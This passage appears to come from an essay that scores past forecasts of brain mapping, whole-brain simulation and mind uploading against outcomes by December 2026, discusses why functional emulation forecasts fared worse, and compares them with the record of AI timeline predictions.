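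In 2023 McIntyre suggested a human upload within five years, a period that ends in 2028. At the same workshop, according to Foresight Institute's summary, Dalrymple presented a plan for uploading on a ten-year timeline for AI. This time he listed the methods he expected to fail, including electron microscopy with the usual lipid stains, and suggested expanding the tissue and labelling its receptors. The summary doesn't include any odds.

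### The scores

| Kind | Forecast | Due | Outcome by December 2026 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Map | MICrONS, 2016: the wiring of 1 mm³ of mouse cortex | 2021 | Images and automatic tracing released on time, most axons unchecked | Mostly met |
| Map | Schons, 2026: a complete larval zebrafish map | End of 2026 | Preliminary version only | Not yet due |
| Map | Kurzweil, 2005: robots scan living brains from inside | Late 2020s | No such device | Not yet due |
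| Map | Seung, 2010: a human connectome will take generations | None | No human connectome | Too vague |
| Size | Modha, 2009: a human-scale simulation | 2019 | Reached in 2012 with chip-like units, in 2022 with a model of the whole brain | Met, or three years late |
| Size | Modha, 2009: the same in near real time | 2019 | At least 65 times too slow in 2022 | Missed |
| Size | Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008: $1 million buys enough computing for a human brain of spiking neurons, on the faster price trend | 2019 | Prices followed the slower trend | Missed |
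| Function | Markram, 2009: a working human brain | 2019 | Not built | Missed |
| Function | Markram, 2012: a complete rodent brain | 2014 | Mouse cortex only | Missed |
| Function | Markram, 2012: a complete human brain | 2023 | Not built | Missed |
| Function | Human Brain Project, 2010: "pave the way" to a simulated brain | None | Atlas, tools and partial models | Too vague |
| Function | Dalrymple, 2011: a functional worm simulation, 76% | June 2014 | Not built | Missed |
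| Function | Dalrymple, 2011: the same, 99.8% | January 2020 | Not built | Missed |
| Function | A reader, 2011: no worm emulation, 90% | 2015 | None existed | Met |
| Function | Kurzweil, 2005: software models of human intelligence | Mid-2020s | Language models, which nobody derived from brain scans | Too vague |
| Function | McIntyre, 2023: a human upload | 2028 | No mouse connectome yet | Not yet due |
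| Function | Collins, 2018: an emulated insect | 2038 | Wiring maps and simple models | Not yet due |
| Function | Kurzweil, 2005: human uploading | End of the 2030s | Not built | Not yet due |
| Body | Itskov, 2011: a robot body controlled by thought | 2020 | Robots and robotic limbs | Partly met |
| Body | Itskov, 2011: a brain transplanted into an artificial body | 2025 | Not done | Missed |
| Function | Itskov, 2011: a personality in an artificial brain | 2035 | Not built | Not yet due |

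The last avatar, the hologram-like body, isn't in the table because it is hard to say what would count as one.

### Do maps and size really do better?

Forecasts about brain maps and the scale of simulations seem at first sight to have held up better than forecasts about faithful function. The one map forecast whose date has passed was mostly met, and human-scale simulation arrived early or a few years late. Every optimistic forecast of faithful function whose date has passed was missed, and nothing they predicted has been achieved since.

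Size is easier to increase than faithful function. A team that wants a bigger simulation can wait for a bigger computer, and one that wants a bigger map can buy more microscopes and pay more proofreaders. Money and patience don't guarantee faithful function, because it depends on finding out which details matter and then measuring them. Size is also easier to claim, because the builders choose how simple the neurons are and how to guess the wiring. With a large enough computer, they can always simulate 86 billion simplified neurons, about as many neurons as a human brain has.

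But several cases don't fit this pattern. Mapping forecasts can also fail: the complete zebrafish map looks likely to be late, and there is no sign of Kurzweil's scanning robots. Two of the three forecasts about computing scale in the table missed. And one forecast about function, the reader's bet against the worm, was easily met. That last case suggests that optimism was part of the problem, and that functional forecasts may look bad mainly because enthusiasts made them.

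Nobody seems to have forecast the field's best functional results, either. No well-known forecast gave a date for the fly model that predicts which neurons trigger feeding, or for the models of mouse visual cortex that predict responses to new films. If someone had written in 2014 that a wiring map would predict simple fly reflexes within ten years, the functional column would contain a success.

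Ambition is probably the biggest confounder in this comparison. MICrONS set out to map about 1/500 of a mouse brain with the money already committed, while Markram set out to build a whole human brain before he had most of the money. MICrONS would have failed as badly as he did if it had promised a whole human connectome. Markram might have done about as well as MICrONS by promising only a cubic millimetre of working mouse cortex by 2021.

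MICrONS allows a fairer comparison because one programme with one budget had both kinds of goal. It was meant to produce a map, and also to uncover the cortex's algorithms and use them to improve machine learning. The map came out on time. The programme's recordings also led to one of the visual cortex models, but algorithms found in that cubic millimetre have had no obvious influence on today's AI systems. The mapping goal was again met more fully, though this is one programme, and improving machine learning was a much vaguer target than filling a volume with traced neurons.

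### How little a handful of cases can say

The table lists five missed dates for faithful function, not counting Itskov's transplant, which required no model of a brain. Suppose forecasts of this kind come true with probability $p$, independently of one another. The chance that $n$ of them all fail is $(1-p)^n$. To find the highest success rate that five failures leave reasonably plausible, set that chance to 5%:

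$$(1-p)^5 = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx 0.45.$$

So even five independent failures would be compatible with a success rate of almost one in two.

The five dates aren't independent, however. Three are Markram's, and they all rest on the same method and the same hopes of funding. The other two are Dalrymple's, and since work on the worm was unfinished in 2020, it was necessarily unfinished in 2014. Counting each man's project once gives $n = 2$, and the same calculation then gives $p \approx 0.78$, so the two failures can't rule out a kind of forecast that succeeds three times in four.

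The contrast with maps is just as weak. With MICrONS as one success and the two people as two failures, the success would be the map one time in three even if success had nothing to do with the kind of forecast. The case for the pattern therefore rests mostly on the explanation of why function is harder, and only a little on the scores.

### Which forecasts people remember

The list is also a biased sample. Writers return to Markram's talk because it was public, precise and wrong. His 2006 remark that the project might outlast everyone alive was much more accurate, but hardly anyone quotes it. Laboratories also make hundreds of small forecasts in grant applications, such as how many neurons they will trace by the third year. Many of those presumably come true, but nobody collects them. A success rate based on famous forecasts could therefore be far lower than the rate for forecasts in general.

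Some of the famous predictions may not have been sincere forecasts. When Markram published his chart, he was competing for a prize of up to €1 billion, which the article mentions. Timothy O'Leary, a Cambridge neuroscientist who wasn't part of the Human Brain Project, told *Nature* that it might not have won the money "without some kind of ridiculously ambitious goal". A pitch has to describe what could happen if the work were funded and everything went well, but readers then treat it as a prediction of what will happen. The project received €607 million, so its defenders could say that the funding condition was never met, although it's hard to believe that another €400 million would have been enough to simulate a human brain.

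Modha's forecast has the same ambiguity, though it is milder. He wrote that a simulation "may become possible", given a certain machine. Read strictly, he claimed only that the machine would be powerful enough, which would not be refuted if nobody had run such a simulation in 2019. The machine didn't exist in 2019 either, so he was wrong on both readings. But a forecaster who gives no date for the machine can use that wording to avoid ever being wrong.

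### Delays that have not ended

It is tempting to ask how late these forecasts usually run, and to correct the next one by that amount. The trouble is that only completed delays have a length. Modha's human-scale simulation came three years late, if the Fudan model counts. The human brain that Markram promised for 2019 is seven years late so far, his rodent brain twelve, and the worm simulation that Dalrymple thought likely by 2014 also twelve. Averaging only the forecasts that eventually came true gives a delay of three years. Including the others at their current values gives

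$$\frac{3 + 7 + 12 + 12}{4} = 8.5 \text{ years},$$

and this is a minimum, which grows by nine months for every year in which none of the three arrives.

The forecasts look worse when the delay is compared with the time originally allowed. Markram allowed ten years for a human brain, and 17 have passed. Dalrymple allowed at most three for the worm, and 15 have passed, so he underestimated the time at least fivefold. There is no good reason to multiply Collins's 20 years for an emulated insect by five as well, which would move the date to 2118. Dalrymple was planning a small project that he soon left, while Collins was guessing what a whole field could do, and a field's work continues when one person leaves.

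### How predictions of human-level AI fared

Forecasts of AI have a longer record. In *How We're Predicting AI* (2012), Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala collected 95 dated predictions of when machines would match human intelligence, going back to the 1950s. More than a third placed it about 15 to 25 years away, whenever they were made. Experts' dates were much like those of non-experts, as were recent predictions and old ones that had already failed. Armstrong and Sotala concluded that expertise helped little in predicting such dates, partly because AI researchers never got the quick, repeated feedback that makes experts in other fields reliable.

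Brain emulation forecasters also lack feedback and favour round numbers. Markram and Modha both chose ten years in 2009, and Collins chose 20. Modha based his ten years on a calculation that others could check, so we can tell that he overestimated the growth in supercomputers and overlooked the overhead of sending small messages. Sandberg also wrote out the assumptions behind his date of 2064, although nobody can score the date itself for decades. Markram gave others much less to check when he forecast ten years in his TED talk.

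AI progress since 2012 is a warning against reading too much into a run of failed predictions. Decades of predictions had proved too early by Armstrong and Sotala's time, but adding 20 years to every new date to correct for this would have backfired. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* looks back at a 2020 forecast by Ajeya Cotra, who estimated how much computing it would take to train a human-level AI, based partly on the brain's computing power. Her central estimate fell in the 2050s, which the review judges about 20 years too late, even though most of the assumptions her critics attacked turned out to be right. Modha's forecast, which also drew on the brain's computing power, was too early.
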